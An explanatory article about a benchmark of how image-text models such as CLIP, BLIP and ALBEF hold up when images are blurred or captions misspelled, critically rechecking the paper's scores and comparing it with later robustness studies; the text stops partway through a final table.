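# Ding Zhao's robustness benchmarking of multimodal models under distribution shift

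## What the benchmark tests and how it was built

Image-text models relate pictures to language. Some match photographs to captions, some write captions, and others generate pictures from captions. They learn from large collections of images and text, mostly from the web, and researchers usually compare them on standard test sets of clear photographs and correctly spelled sentences. In everyday use, they also receive blurred snapshots, heavily compressed files and captions with typing errors. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model is robust to a shift if its answers stay accurate despite it.

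Ding Zhao, who directs the Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) with seven others. The researchers altered the images or captions in existing test sets in controlled ways and measured how much worse 12 image-text models performed. Each alteration, which they call a perturbation, should preserve the meaning of the image or caption, so the right answer stays the same and a lower score counts against the model.

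Their formal definition of distribution shift fits this design. A shift occurs when the distribution of inputs x for a given answer y differs between the training data, p_tr(x | y), and the test data, p_te(x | y). For example, if y is "kitten", the test images still show kittens but look different from the training images.

Researchers had already studied robustness extensively in models that handle only images or only text. For models that combine the two, Qiu and colleagues found only scattered work: a few attacks on single models such as CLIP, a test set of adversarial questions about images, and a study of video-text models limited to retrieval. They set out to test many models on several tasks with one set of perturbations.

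### Authors and versions

Jielin Qiu, the first author, and Zhao are the two authors from Carnegie Mellon. The journal version lists Yi Zhu, Xingjian Shi and Mu Li at Boson AI, Florian Wenzel at Mirelo AI, Zhiqiang Tang at Amazon Web Services, and Bo Li at Amazon Web Services and the University of Chicago. According to a note in the paper, Zhu, Shi, Wenzel and Mu Li did the work while at Amazon. The study and its claims belong to all eight authors, not to Zhao in particular.

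The study began as *Benchmarking Robustness under Distribution Shift of Multimodal Image-Text Models*, which Qiu and colleagues presented at DistShift, a workshop at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. That version already had the full set of perturbations but covered six models and three tasks. A longer version, whose abstract is still on the project page, added image captioning and text-to-image generation and raised the number of models to nine. The version that Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* covers 12 models and five tasks, although its conclusion still mentions nine models.

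All 12 models date from 2021 to 2023, so at the end of 2026 even the newest of them is about three years old.

### The five tasks

In image-text retrieval, the model has to find the photograph in the test set that matches a given sentence, such as one about apples in an orange strainer, or find a sentence that matches a given photograph. The test data come from Flickr30K (1,000 images) and COCO (5,000 images), two collections of photographs with five captions per image.

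In the visual reasoning task, the model sees two pictures and a statement, such as "Each picture contains exactly one dog", and decides whether the statement is true of the pair. The task uses the NLVR2 dataset, which has two test sets of nearly 7,000 items each.

In visual entailment, a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it, or could be true or false given what the picture shows. If the picture shows a man playing a guitar on a stage, "A man is making music" follows from it, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" could be true or false. The benchmark uses the SNLI-VE dataset, with 1,000 images and about 6,600 sentences in each of its two portions.

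In image captioning, a model describes a picture in words. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the captioning model BLIP mistook a tabby kitten for a woman or a dog after noise, blur or pixelation had degraded the photograph. In text-to-image generation, a model creates a picture from a caption. In their example of this task, when a caption that mentioned a tree contained errors, the generated picture had no tree. Both tasks use COCO.

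| Task | Data | Altered side | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text retrieval | Flickr30K, COCO | image or text | CLIP, ViLT, TCL, ALBEF, BLIP | recall, RSUM |
| Visual reasoning | NLVR2 | image or text | ALBEF, ViLT, BLIP, TCL, METER | accuracy |
| Visual entailment | SNLI-VE | image or text | ALBEF, TCL, METER | accuracy |
| Image captioning | COCO | image | BLIP, GRIT, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2 | overlap with reference captions |
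| Text-to-image generation | COCO | text | Stable Diffusion, GLIDE | image-quality distances, Missing Object Rate |

CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching images with text, trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. The journal version added LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Unlike the other models, these three each connect an image encoder to a large language model.

Qiu and colleagues tested each model only on tasks that its developers had studied, using the weights those developers had released. No model was tested on all five tasks. BLIP, ALBEF and TCL were tested on three and CLIP on one, so the benchmark cannot provide an overall ranking of the 12 models.

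The scores also depend on whether a model is zero-shot, meaning it runs as pre-trained, or fine-tuned, meaning it has had further training on the task's own data. For retrieval, the benchmark tests CLIP and TCL in both forms, and ViLT, ALBEF and BLIP only after fine-tuning.

### Altering the images

The image perturbations come almost entirely from ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark in which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied common kinds of image damage to test robustness. Qiu and colleagues use 17 perturbations in five groups:

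- Noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, which imitate poor light, the grain of light itself and faulty bits.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. Zoom blur imitates a camera that moves rapidly toward an object.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: changes of contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- Stylize: a single perturbation, which gives the photograph the look of another image. It comes from a different benchmark, Stylized-ImageNet, and breaks up the shapes and textures in the picture.

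Each of the 17 kinds of damage has five severity levels, which makes 85 variants. Those that were already in ImageNet-C keep its settings so that the results can be compared with earlier work. For JPEG compression, the quality setting drops from 25 at the mildest level to 7 at the harshest. For zoom blur, the largest zoom factor rises from 1.11 to 1.33. All the levels are preset rather than tuned to a particular model's weaknesses, as they would be in an adversarial attack. A few such attacks are tested separately in an appendix.

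Level 3 of one perturbation may not do as much damage as level 3 of another, which matters for any claim that models are especially sensitive to one kind. Qiu and colleagues checked this with two standard measures of how much an altered image differs from the original. SSIM compares structure and LPIPS estimates perceived difference; for identical images, SSIM equals 1 and LPIPS equals 0. They conclude that the loss of quality is the same across perturbations, so differences in the models' scores must come from the nature of the damage.

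The paper's own measurements vary more than that. At the harshest level, SSIM ranges from 0.19 for Gaussian and impulse noise to 0.45 for brightness and JPEG compression, and LPIPS ranges from 0.52 for frost to 0.99 for three of the noise types. The conclusion still holds for some comparisons. Zoom blur changes the image less than Gaussian noise at all five levels on both measures, so if zoom blur hurts a model more, the amount of visible damage is probably not the reason. But brightness and JPEG compression are among the mildest changes, so if they hurt a model less, that may be the reason.

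### Altering the text

The benchmark has 16 text perturbations: six change characters, five change words and five rewrite the whole sentence. The character and word perturbations each have five severity levels. The sentence perturbations have only one, because a change such as putting a sentence in the passive has no degrees. This makes 60 variants in all, 55 from the character and word perturbations and five from the sentence perturbations.

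Qiu and colleagues illustrate them with a COCO caption, "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples."

| Level | Perturbation | What happens to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Keyboard | nearby keys give "bowk" and "witj" |
| Character | OCR (scanning error) | digits replace letters: "0range", "app1es" |
| Character | Insert | "apples" becomes "atpples" |
| Character | Replace | "bowl" becomes "towl", "filled" becomes "fillet" |
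| Character | Swap | "metal" becomes "meatl" |
| Character | Delete | "orange" loses its last letter |
| Word | Synonym replacement | "alloy" stands in for "metal" |
| Word | Insertion | the strainer is now "old" |
| Word | Swap | "bowl strainer" turns into "strainer bowl" |
| Word | Deletion | "filled" drops out |
| Word | Punctuation | a stray question mark follows "bowl" |
| Sentence | Formal | the strainer "contains" apples |
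| Sentence | Casual | the bowl "is filled with" apples |
| Sentence | Passive | "Some apples are in" the strainer |
| Sentence | Active | "There are apples in" the strainer |
| Sentence | Back translation | after a trip through German, the apples "are placed in" it |

The character errors represent typing and scanning mistakes, the word changes different writing habits, and the sentence changes differences in style or translation errors.

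Even in this showcase example, the changes sometimes alter the meaning. The inserted "old" adds a claim about the strainer that the photograph may not support, and the casual version replaces the strainer with a metal bowl. A person would probably still match both sentences to the photograph, because nothing else in a large collection is likely to fit better. Such changes matter more in visual reasoning, where deleting a single word can change whether a statement is true.

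### Two checks on meaning

Because a careless edit could spoil a test item, the authors built an automatic filter for the text. A language model trained to recognize paraphrases turns the original and altered sentences into lists of numbers, and a program computes how similar the lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the altered sentence goes into the benchmark. Otherwise, the program perturbs the original again and repeats the comparison, up to 100 times. The benchmark excludes any sentence that still fails.

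The filter's strictness depends on its threshold, which Qiu and colleagues do not report. The filter may also make the benchmark's text perturbations milder than they seem. The paraphrase model is itself a text model, so typing errors can confuse it too. When that happens, the program discards the attempt and draws another, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that at least one text model can handle. Images went through no such filter, which may skew comparisons between the damage from image perturbations and the damage from text perturbations.

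In the second check, ten volunteers each viewed 5,000 image-text pairs, one at a time, in which either the image or the text had been perturbed, and decided whether the two still counted as a pair. They accepted 99.00% of the pairs on average, and individual rates ranged from 98.50% to 99.42%. Such small variation across 50,000 judgments is good evidence that most of the pairs still match after perturbation.

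This evidence covers only COCO, though. The volunteers saw none of the NLVR2 or SNLI-VE items, where small changes of wording matter more. The rates are also averages over all perturbations and severities, so a few bad kinds of perturbation could go unnoticed among many harmless ones. Qiu and colleagues describe every pair in the sample as an altered version of a true pair and mention no deliberate mismatches. Without mismatches, a volunteer who accepted every pair would have scored 100%.

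The volunteers did not do the models' tasks either. Recognizing that a blurred photograph still fits its caption is much easier than picking that caption out of several thousand, or deciding whether a statement follows from a picture, so the 99% is not a human baseline for those tasks. People might also lose some accuracy on the harsher perturbations, but the study did not measure how much. A model's drop from its score on the unaltered data can therefore be compared with another model's drop, but not with a person's.

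### From recall to a robustness score

Retrieval has the most detailed scoring, and most of the paper's worked comparisons use it. The basic measure is recall at K, the percentage of searches in which a correct match appears among the model's top K results. Qiu and colleagues calculate it for K = 1, 5 and 10 in both search directions, then add the six percentages to get RSUM, which has a maximum of 600.

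For example, on Flickr30K with zoom blur, zero-shot CLIP has recalls of 62.3, 84.6 and 90.6 when retrieving text for an image, and 54.8, 79.2 and 86.3 when retrieving an image for a text, averaged over the five severity levels. The six recalls sum to 457.8.

RSUM, the sum of the six recall scores, understates the losses that a user would notice most. The same model ranks a correct caption first in 85.2% of searches when only the brightness changes, but in 62.3% with zoom blur, a relative drop of 27%. It places a correct caption in the top ten in 98.9% and 90.6% of searches, a drop of 8%. RSUM falls by 14% because it weights first-place and top-ten results equally.

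To turn scores into a measure of robustness, the authors define the MultiModal Impact score, or MMI:

MMI = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

A lower MMI means a more robust model. The perturbed score is an average, first over severity levels and then over perturbations. For example, zero-shot CLIP has an RSUM of 533.7 on the unaltered Flickr30K and an average of 499.2 over the 17 image perturbations. Dividing the loss of 34.5 points by 533.7 gives an MMI of 6.5%. The average weights all perturbations equally, regardless of how common each one is in a given application, so the MMI does not predict the loss in any particular application.

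The benchmark uses a relative measure of robustness, following an argument from earlier work on image classifiers. A model whose score drops less than another's between familiar and unfamiliar data counts as more robust, even if the other model still scores higher on the unfamiliar data. This separates robustness from general ability, which is useful for researchers who want to know what makes a model stable. It also departs from the paper's first definition, under which a model is robust if its predictions on unfamiliar data are still accurate.

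How far the two ideas can come apart is visible in the retrieval results on COCO with altered images:

| Model | Clean RSUM | Perturbed RSUM | Points lost | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 394.5 | 350.3 | 44.2 | 11.2% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 516.6 | 458.7 | 57.9 | 11.2% |

The two models are equally robust by MMI, but BLIP scores 64 points higher with damaged images than CLIP does with perfect ones, so BLIP is clearly the better choice for searching poor photographs. (The 17 separate values that Qiu and colleagues print for BLIP actually average 457.3, which gives an MMI of 11.5%, but the difference does not affect this comparison.) Readers need both the MMI and the ordinary scores, which the paper prints next to each other.

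The comparison is also uneven because the case for relative loss depends on the clean score coming from the kind of data the model trained on. That holds for BLIP, which had further training on COCO. Zero-shot CLIP had none, so even the unaltered COCO test is something of a shift for it. Any performance CLIP loses to that shift lowers its clean score but isn't counted in its MMI.

MMIs from different tasks do not compare well either, because the scores can worsen by different amounts. In visual reasoning, guessing gets about half the answers right, so a model with 80% clean accuracy has fallen to roughly the level of guessing when its MMI reaches 37.5%. A retrieval score can fall almost to zero, which is an MMI of nearly 100%. The main score for generated images, FID, measures distance from real images and has no upper limit. Lower FID is better, so the formula gives a negative number when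 quality drops, and the authors report its absolute value as the loss. With keyboard errors in the captions, Stable Diffusion's FID rises from 218.8 to 315.9 when it draws four images per caption, an MMI of 44%. On a variant of FID, with 16 images per caption, the MMI is 168%.

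## What the tests found, and what the tables support

Qiu and colleagues report that every retrieval model lost accuracy when they altered either the images or the text. They conclude that altering images did more damage than altering text, that zoom blur was the worst image perturbation, and that character errors were the worst text perturbation. They name BLIP as the most robust retrieval model and suggest this may be because it was trained to generate text. They also use the results of another model, TCL, to recommend how to train future models.

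The paper includes most of the underlying scores, so readers can check these conclusions. The conclusion about character errors is the best supported. The comparison between images and text depends on the task and the mix of perturbations, and the training advice is based on a result that is probably a mistake.

The clean scores are a weak point throughout because, according to the appendix, Qiu and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced the models. If their own set-up differed from the developers', any resulting difference in scores counts as an effect of the perturbation. This seems to have happened with TCL in visual reasoning. TCL scores 82.4% on the development set when stray punctuation marks are added to the statements, against a clean score of 80.5%. Stray punctuation is unlikely to help, and with nearly 7,000 items, a gap of almost two points is too large to be chance.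 TCL's clean score in this set-up was probably higher than the published one, which would make its MMI, the relative loss from the clean score, too low.

### Images against text

In retrieval, the image perturbations do more harm than the text perturbations in 12 of 14 comparisons (seven model versions on two datasets). The two exceptions are both zero-shot CLIP, which loses 6.5% from image perturbations and 7.8% from text perturbations on Flickr30K, and 11.2% and 13.4% on COCO. The COCO text figure is doubtful because six kinds of character error give CLIP almost the same RSUM there, between 285.4 and 286.4, while on Flickr30K the same six give scores from 431.8 to 478.2. The near-identical scores suggest a mistake in how the altered captions were prepared or loaded.

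The severity of blur and the severity of misspelling have no common scale, so the comparison between image and text results depends on which perturbations go into each average. The text average includes five types of sentence rewrite, such as more formal wording, that barely affect the models, while the image average has no comparable group. The last column below averages the printed scores for only the six character errors, leaving out the word and sentence changes.

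| Model on Flickr30K | MMI, images | MMI, all text changes | MMI, character errors only (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 21.7% | 11.8% | 22.9% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5% | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3% | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2% | 11.0% | 20.2% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 9.2% | 3.9% | 8.9% |

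For five of the seven, typing and scanning errors alone do more harm than the average image perturbation. Text errors are therefore the greater concern for a search service whose users type carelessly but upload clean photographs.

In visual entailment, text changes do more harm than image changes, even with the rewrites included. The three models lose 3.9% to 4.7% from image changes and 8.1% to 8.6% from text changes. (The table lists an image loss of 8.3% for ALBEF on the test set, but the scores in the same table, 80.91 clean and 77.24 perturbed, give 4.5%.) The task may explain the reversal, since the answer depends on the exact wording of one sentence. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced ALBEF, also notes that the test data for this task are reportedly noisy.

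The text loss may be an underestimate. On the development set, ALBEF scores 80.56% under each of five perturbations: inserted punctuation and the formal, casual, passive and active rewrites. Five different sets of sentences are unlikely to produce the same score to two decimals, so some of these changes may never have reached the model.

The visual reasoning results mostly follow the same pattern. On the test set, ViLT loses 4.7% from images and 6.9% from text, and METER loses 5.7% and 6.6%. TCL loses 4.4% from images and, after correcting an error in the paper, 4.8% from text. The paper prints TCL's text loss as 11.0% because its text average leaves out the back-translation score but still divides by 16. That error makes TCL look like the clearest reversal of all.

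BLIP loses 7.3% either way in this task, but its scores seem to come from a very small sample. All its development-set scores are consistent with a test of 41 items, and nearly all its test-set scores with one of 39, although the full sets have almost 7,000 items each. With so few items, chance can move a score by several points. BLIP's accuracy on the development set even rises from 82.5% to 85.4% when Gaussian noise is added to the pictures.

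### Zoom blur and typing errors

Zoom blur can severely degrade performance. ALBEF ranks a correct caption first for 77.6% of unaltered COCO photographs, but for only 29.4% after zoom blur. Zoom blur also lowers the CIDEr score of BLIP's captions from 133.3 to 45.9. CIDEr compares a caption with human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Pixelation causes the next-largest drop for BLIP, to 68.6.

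Qiu and colleagues write that zoom blur consistently has the highest impact across all five tasks, but this cannot be right for text-to-image generation, where only the captions were altered. In retrieval, zoom blur is the worst perturbation in nine of the 14 comparisons. On Flickr30K, stylizing harms both versions of CLIP more, and pixelation harms both versions of TCL more. On COCO, snow is slightly worse for fine-tuned CLIP. Pixelation is also worse than zoom blur for METER in visual entailment. In all these cases, the scores under zoom blur are still near the lowest, so it is a sensible perturbation to test first.

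The researchers also tested 14 image-only classifiers, which assign a photograph to a category, and again found zoom blur the most harmful. Average accuracy across the 14 is lowest under zoom blur, at 44.5%, but accuracy under defocus blur, impulse noise and shot noise is within about a percentage point of that. Zoom blur is the worst perturbation for only three of the classifiers, while some form of noise is the worst for eight.

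Glass blur affects the two groups differently. It is among the mildest perturbations for the image-text models, and BLIP's CIDEr falls only to 128.1. The classifiers average 47% under glass blur, much closer to their result for zoom blur than to their 75% for changed brightness. Image size may be one reason. Glass blur moves pixels by a few positions, so if the researchers applied it to large photographs that the models then shrank, much of the damage would have disappeared. Zoom blur scales with the image, so shrinking would not remove it. The paper does not test this explanation.

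The results for character errors are much more consistent. In all 14 retrieval comparisons, even the mildest of the six character errors lowers performance more than the worst word or sentence change. Keyboard errors and random letter replacements are usually the most harmful, and scanning errors the least. ALBEF ranks the right photograph first in 60.7% of searches when the COCO caption is spelled correctly, and in 38.0% when it contains keyboard errors. The researchers report the same pattern for text-only language models.

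Misspellings probably hurt these models more than synonyms or passive constructions do because the models split text into words and word fragments. A misspelled word breaks into fragments that rarely occurred together in training, while a synonym or a passive construction still consists of familiar pieces. People can easily read many of these misspellings, so this is a real weakness of the models. A spelling corrector run on the text first might remove part of it.

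### Which models held up best

Qiu and colleagues write that BLIP has the lowest MMI for both image and text perturbations on both retrieval datasets. The tables support this only for text, where BLIP loses 3.9% on Flickr30K and 6.6% on COCO, and ALBEF is next with 4.5% and 7.7%. For images, BLIP's 9.2% on Flickr30K is higher than the scores of ALBEF and both versions of CLIP, and on COCO BLIP only ties with zero-shot CLIP. A few lines earlier, Qiu and colleagues write that zero-shot CLIP is more robust to image changes than the other models, possibly because it was trained on such a large and varied dataset.

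To explain BLIP's results, the researchers point to its encoder-decoder design and its generative objective, meaning that it learned partly by writing captions word by word. The abstract of the 2022 workshop version, *Benchmarking Robustness under Distribution Shift of Multimodal Image-Text Models*, reports as an observation that models with generative objectives "tend to be more robust". The journal version more accurately calls this a hypothesis. BLIP is the only retrieval model of this type in the study, and it also differs from the others in that its developers used a captioning model and a filter to clean up the web captions it learned from. Those cleaner captions could equally explain its lead. A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether they have the generative objective.

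The advice drawn from TCL has a more serious problem. In *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022) built TCL on the approach of ALBEF, which learns to give matching images and texts similar internal representations and to keep mismatched ones apart. TCL adds the same kind of comparison within each medium. It learns to give similar representations to two randomly altered copies of one photograph, and to two passes of one sentence through the text encoder with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Qiu and colleagues found TCL significantly more robust than ALBEF, credited this added objective, and recommended that developers consider relations within each medium as well as between the two.

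The idea is reasonable, at least for images, because training a model to treat altered copies of a photograph alike resembles training it for robustness. The evidence comes almost entirely from visual reasoning, where ALBEF appears to lose about 37% of its accuracy and TCL about 4% to 5%. But ALBEF's accuracy is between 50.5% and 53.5% under every image and text perturbation, and guessing would get about 50%. A change in brightness leaves it at 52.8% on the test set, and more formal wording leaves it at 53.4%. If the drop reflected real sensitivity, it would vary with the perturbation, as it does for every other model.

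The more likely explanation is a fault in the evaluation, such as using a version of ALBEF without the right final training for this task. *Align before Fuse* describes an extra training step that prepares ALBEF to handle two pictures at once. Such a fault would not show up in the table, because the table's clean scores for ALBEF, 82.55% and 83.14%, match those published in *Align before Fuse*.

On the other tasks the two models are close. In retrieval, ALBEF has the lower MMI in all four comparisons between the fine-tuned versions:

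| Test | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, images | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Flickr30K, text | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| COCO, images | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| COCO, text | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Entailment test set, images | 4.5% (corrected) | 4.3% |
| Entailment test set, text | 8.6% | 8.2% |

Even if TCL clearly outperformed ALBEF, the result would not show why. Yang and colleagues also added an objective that ties the representation of a whole image or sentence to those of its parts, so comparing the two models tests both additions at once.

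### Newer captioning models

The journal version compares BLIP and GRIT, two captioning models from 2022, with LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, which build on large language models. The scores match ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a caption shares with a human-written one. The printed results make the newer models look clearly more robust, with losses of 8.5% to 11.2%, compared with 16.8% for BLIP and 14.2% for GRIT.

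Most of that difference appears to be an arithmetic error. BLIP's 17 ROUGE-L scores add up to 898.4, which gives an average of 52.8. The paper prints 49.9, which is the total divided by 18. GRIT's average has the same error, but the averages for the three newer models are correct.

| Model | Clean ROUGE-L | Printed MMI | Recalculated MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 60.0 | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| GRIT | 60.7 | 14.2% | 9.1% |
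| LLaVA | 68.6 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.2 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

After the correction, GRIT is more robust than LLaVA and BLIP-2, and only MiniGPT-4 does better. The newer models still score higher on damaged pictures because they start with higher scores.

ROUGE-L also makes all the losses look small. With the same perturbations and correction, BLIP loses 26.0% on CIDEr and GRIT loses 20.5%. Ordinary sentence structure raises a caption's ROUGE-L score, so a caption can name the wrong animal and still score fairly well. The comparison with the three newer models has no CIDEr scores, so those models may also lose more than ROUGE-L suggests.

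### Image generation

For pictures generated from altered captions, the main measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. As Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain, a standard image classifier first turns every real and generated picture into a list of numerical features. FID then compares the averages (μ) and the covariances (Σ, how the features vary together) of the real set r and the generated set g:

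FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID describes the pictures as a group and does not measure whether a given picture matches its caption.

Measured by FID, character errors again do the most harm to both generators, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE. With four pictures per caption, keyboard errors raise Stable Diffusion's FID by 44%, compared with 22% for synonyms and 3% for a formal rewrite.

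The size of these percentages means little, however, because it depends on the clean FID. The increase for keyboard errors grows to 58% with eight pictures per caption and 83% with 16, mostly because the clean FID falls from 218.8 with four pictures to 130.9 with 16. In points, the increase hardly changes, from 97 with four pictures to 108 with 16.

The clean FID probably falls because FID is biased for small samples. Chong and Forsyth showed that the expected score is too high by an amount that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of generated pictures and differs between generators. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that in the worst case the bias of the usual method grows with the square of the number of features divided by the number of pictures. They cite an example in which FID consistently ranks two distributions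 in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples.

Qiu and colleagues used 5,000 captions, so they had at least 20,000 pictures per condition. But they report a standard deviation of about 97 for the clean FID of 218.8, which suggests that they calculated FID for many small groups of pictures and averaged the results. That would make FID's small-sample bias very large. The ordering of the perturbations is probably still reliable, because each comparison uses the same generator and the same number of pictures, and the differences are big. A comparison between Stable Diffusion and GLIDE is less reliable.

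The study's own measure, the Missing Object Rate or MOR, is easier to interpret. GLIP, a model that finds named objects in pictures, receives the list of objects labeled in the original COCO photograph and looks for them in the generated pictures. An object counts as present if GLIP's confidence exceeds a threshold. The score compares the number of objects found with perturbed captions, N_P, with the number found with the original captions, N_GT:

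MOR = (N_P − N_GT) / N_GT

Despite the name "missing object rate" (MOR), a negative value means that objects have gone missing. With four pictures per caption and a confidence threshold of 0.7, replacing characters in the captions gives Stable Diffusion a MOR of −13.25%, meaning that the detector, GLIP, finds about 13% fewer objects. At a threshold of 0.5, the MOR is −6.60%. About half of the apparent loss therefore depends on the confidence threshold, and some of the "missing" objects may be present but poorly drawn.

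The lower threshold also changes the ranking. Deleting whole words then causes a 4.63% loss, greater than the loss from four of the six character errors, and this remains true with eight and 16 pictures. Character errors are clearly the most damaging only at the stricter threshold.

MOR's design creates other limits. COCO's labels include objects that are in the photograph but not in the caption, so a generated image can leave them out and still match the caption. The formula also compares totals, so an extra object in one picture can cancel out a missing one in another. Passive rewrites raise the count by 2% to 3% at the lower threshold.

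### Alignment and attention pictures

To explain the losses, Qiu and colleagues show which parts of a picture the models connect with which words. For retrieval they use optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between the words of a caption and the patches of an image. For captioning and generation they use Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a model's output for a given word. In their examples, BLIP connects words with roughly the right regions when only the brightness changes, but after zoom blur or pixelation it can no longer locate the table or the glasses. Stable Diffusion leaves out the fire hydrant that should be in the image when the caption has keyboard errors, and draws it in the wrong color when a word is deleted.

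These pictures make the failures easier to understand, and they fit the scores. But they are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails to connect a word to the right region. They also don't establish the cause, because heavy blur removes information from the photograph, and that loss could produce both the misplaced highlights and the wrong answer. It would be stronger evidence to measure the alignment between words and regions across a whole test set and check whether it predicts which items a model gets wrong at the same level of blur.

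All these results concern preset perturbations. Changes optimized to mislead a particular model do far more harm. FGSM, a standard attack on images, cuts ALBEF's RSUM on Flickr30K by 43%, compared with 8.7% for the average preset image perturbation.

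## Whether the findings hold for natural shifts and newer models

All the shifts in the main benchmark are synthetic, made by altering existing images and sentences. Qiu and colleagues list this first among the study's limitations and suggest extending the work to real-world shifts. The photographs a model receives in use also differ from its training data in ways nobody designed, such as unfamiliar types of object, odd angles or different lighting.

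### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues asked whether models that withstand synthetic shifts also withstand natural ones, which they define as unmodified images from a different source. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that three of them and a fourth researcher had collected earlier by repeating the procedure used to build the standard ImageNet test set. People classify the two sets about equally well, but the models do worse on ImageNetV2.

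Classifiers that are more accurate on the standard test are usually more accurate on shifted photographs too, so a high score on the shifted set may only reflect general ability. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 78 ordinary classifiers. The curve gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose standard accuracy is x. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that expectation:

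ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. For example, an ordinary classifier as accurate as EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) on the standard test would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

The MMI, the benchmark's relative-loss score, includes all of a model's performance loss, even the part expected of any model with the same clean score. Separating out that part would require a baseline curve built from many ordinary models, but Qiu and colleagues had at most seven model versions per task.

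Among the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions or adversarial attacks barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlations were 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. A likely reason is that a model can learn to ignore noise without learning to recognize a chair from an unusual angle. Robustness to a few corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor of robustness to natural shifts, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets.

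Training on more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One classifier trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. This weakens Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that CLIP is robust because its training set was large and diverse.

Synthetic tests still have clear advantages. Anyone can apply the same blur to any photograph, and the correct answer usually stays the same. Because only the blur changes, it must be the cause of any drop in the score. A new collection of photographs differs from the old one in many ways at once, so a drop is much harder to explain. Taori and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify abandoning research on corruptions. Blurred photographs and misspelled searches are real problems, so the benchmark's results matter even if they predict nothing about other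 shifts. However, they cannot support a general ranking of models by robustness.

### CLIP on natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues tested no image-text models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) partly fills that gap by comparing zero-shot CLIP with ordinary classifiers on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and 11 kinds of attack. The table shows the accuracy of two models that both use a ResNet50 image network.

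| Test images | Ordinary classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Art and other renditions | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| Photographs with a wrong label written on them | 68.7% | 22.6% |

CLIP does far better than the corresponding classifiers on renditions and sketches, even though it scores 14 to 17 points lower on standard ImageNet. On the synthetic shifts and attacks, its accuracy averages 11.8% below theirs, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant drop in robustness. But they also report that its effective robustness on these tests is comparable, so the gap seems to come from CLIP's lower starting accuracy rather than from a larger loss when images are damaged.

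CLIP's advantage on natural shifts may come partly from having seen similar images in training. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled pictures in a public portion of CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on artificially stylized images. The check covers only that portion, because OpenAI has not released the full training set.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues does not cover. CLIP learned to connect images with words, so a wrong word written on a photograph can determine the model's answer.

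### Images against text in later tests

Later studies are also relevant to the benchmark's conclusions about images and text, zoom blur, and character errors. The newest image-reading models in these studies are open-weight, such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The commercial models they cover include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but none of the leading models of late 2026.

The conclusion that image changes do more harm than text changes does not hold in general. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, compared 11 ways of adapting a pre-trained model to a task. They used 96 variants of image damage and 87 of text damage, with the same filter for preserving meaning as Qiu and colleagues. The losses below are shares of the clean score, measured at the harshest severity level after full fine-tuning of CLIP-BART,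 a model that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

| Task | Loss from image changes | Loss from text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 15.1% | 26.4% |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| Visual reasoning (NLVR2) | 9.7% | 12.9% |

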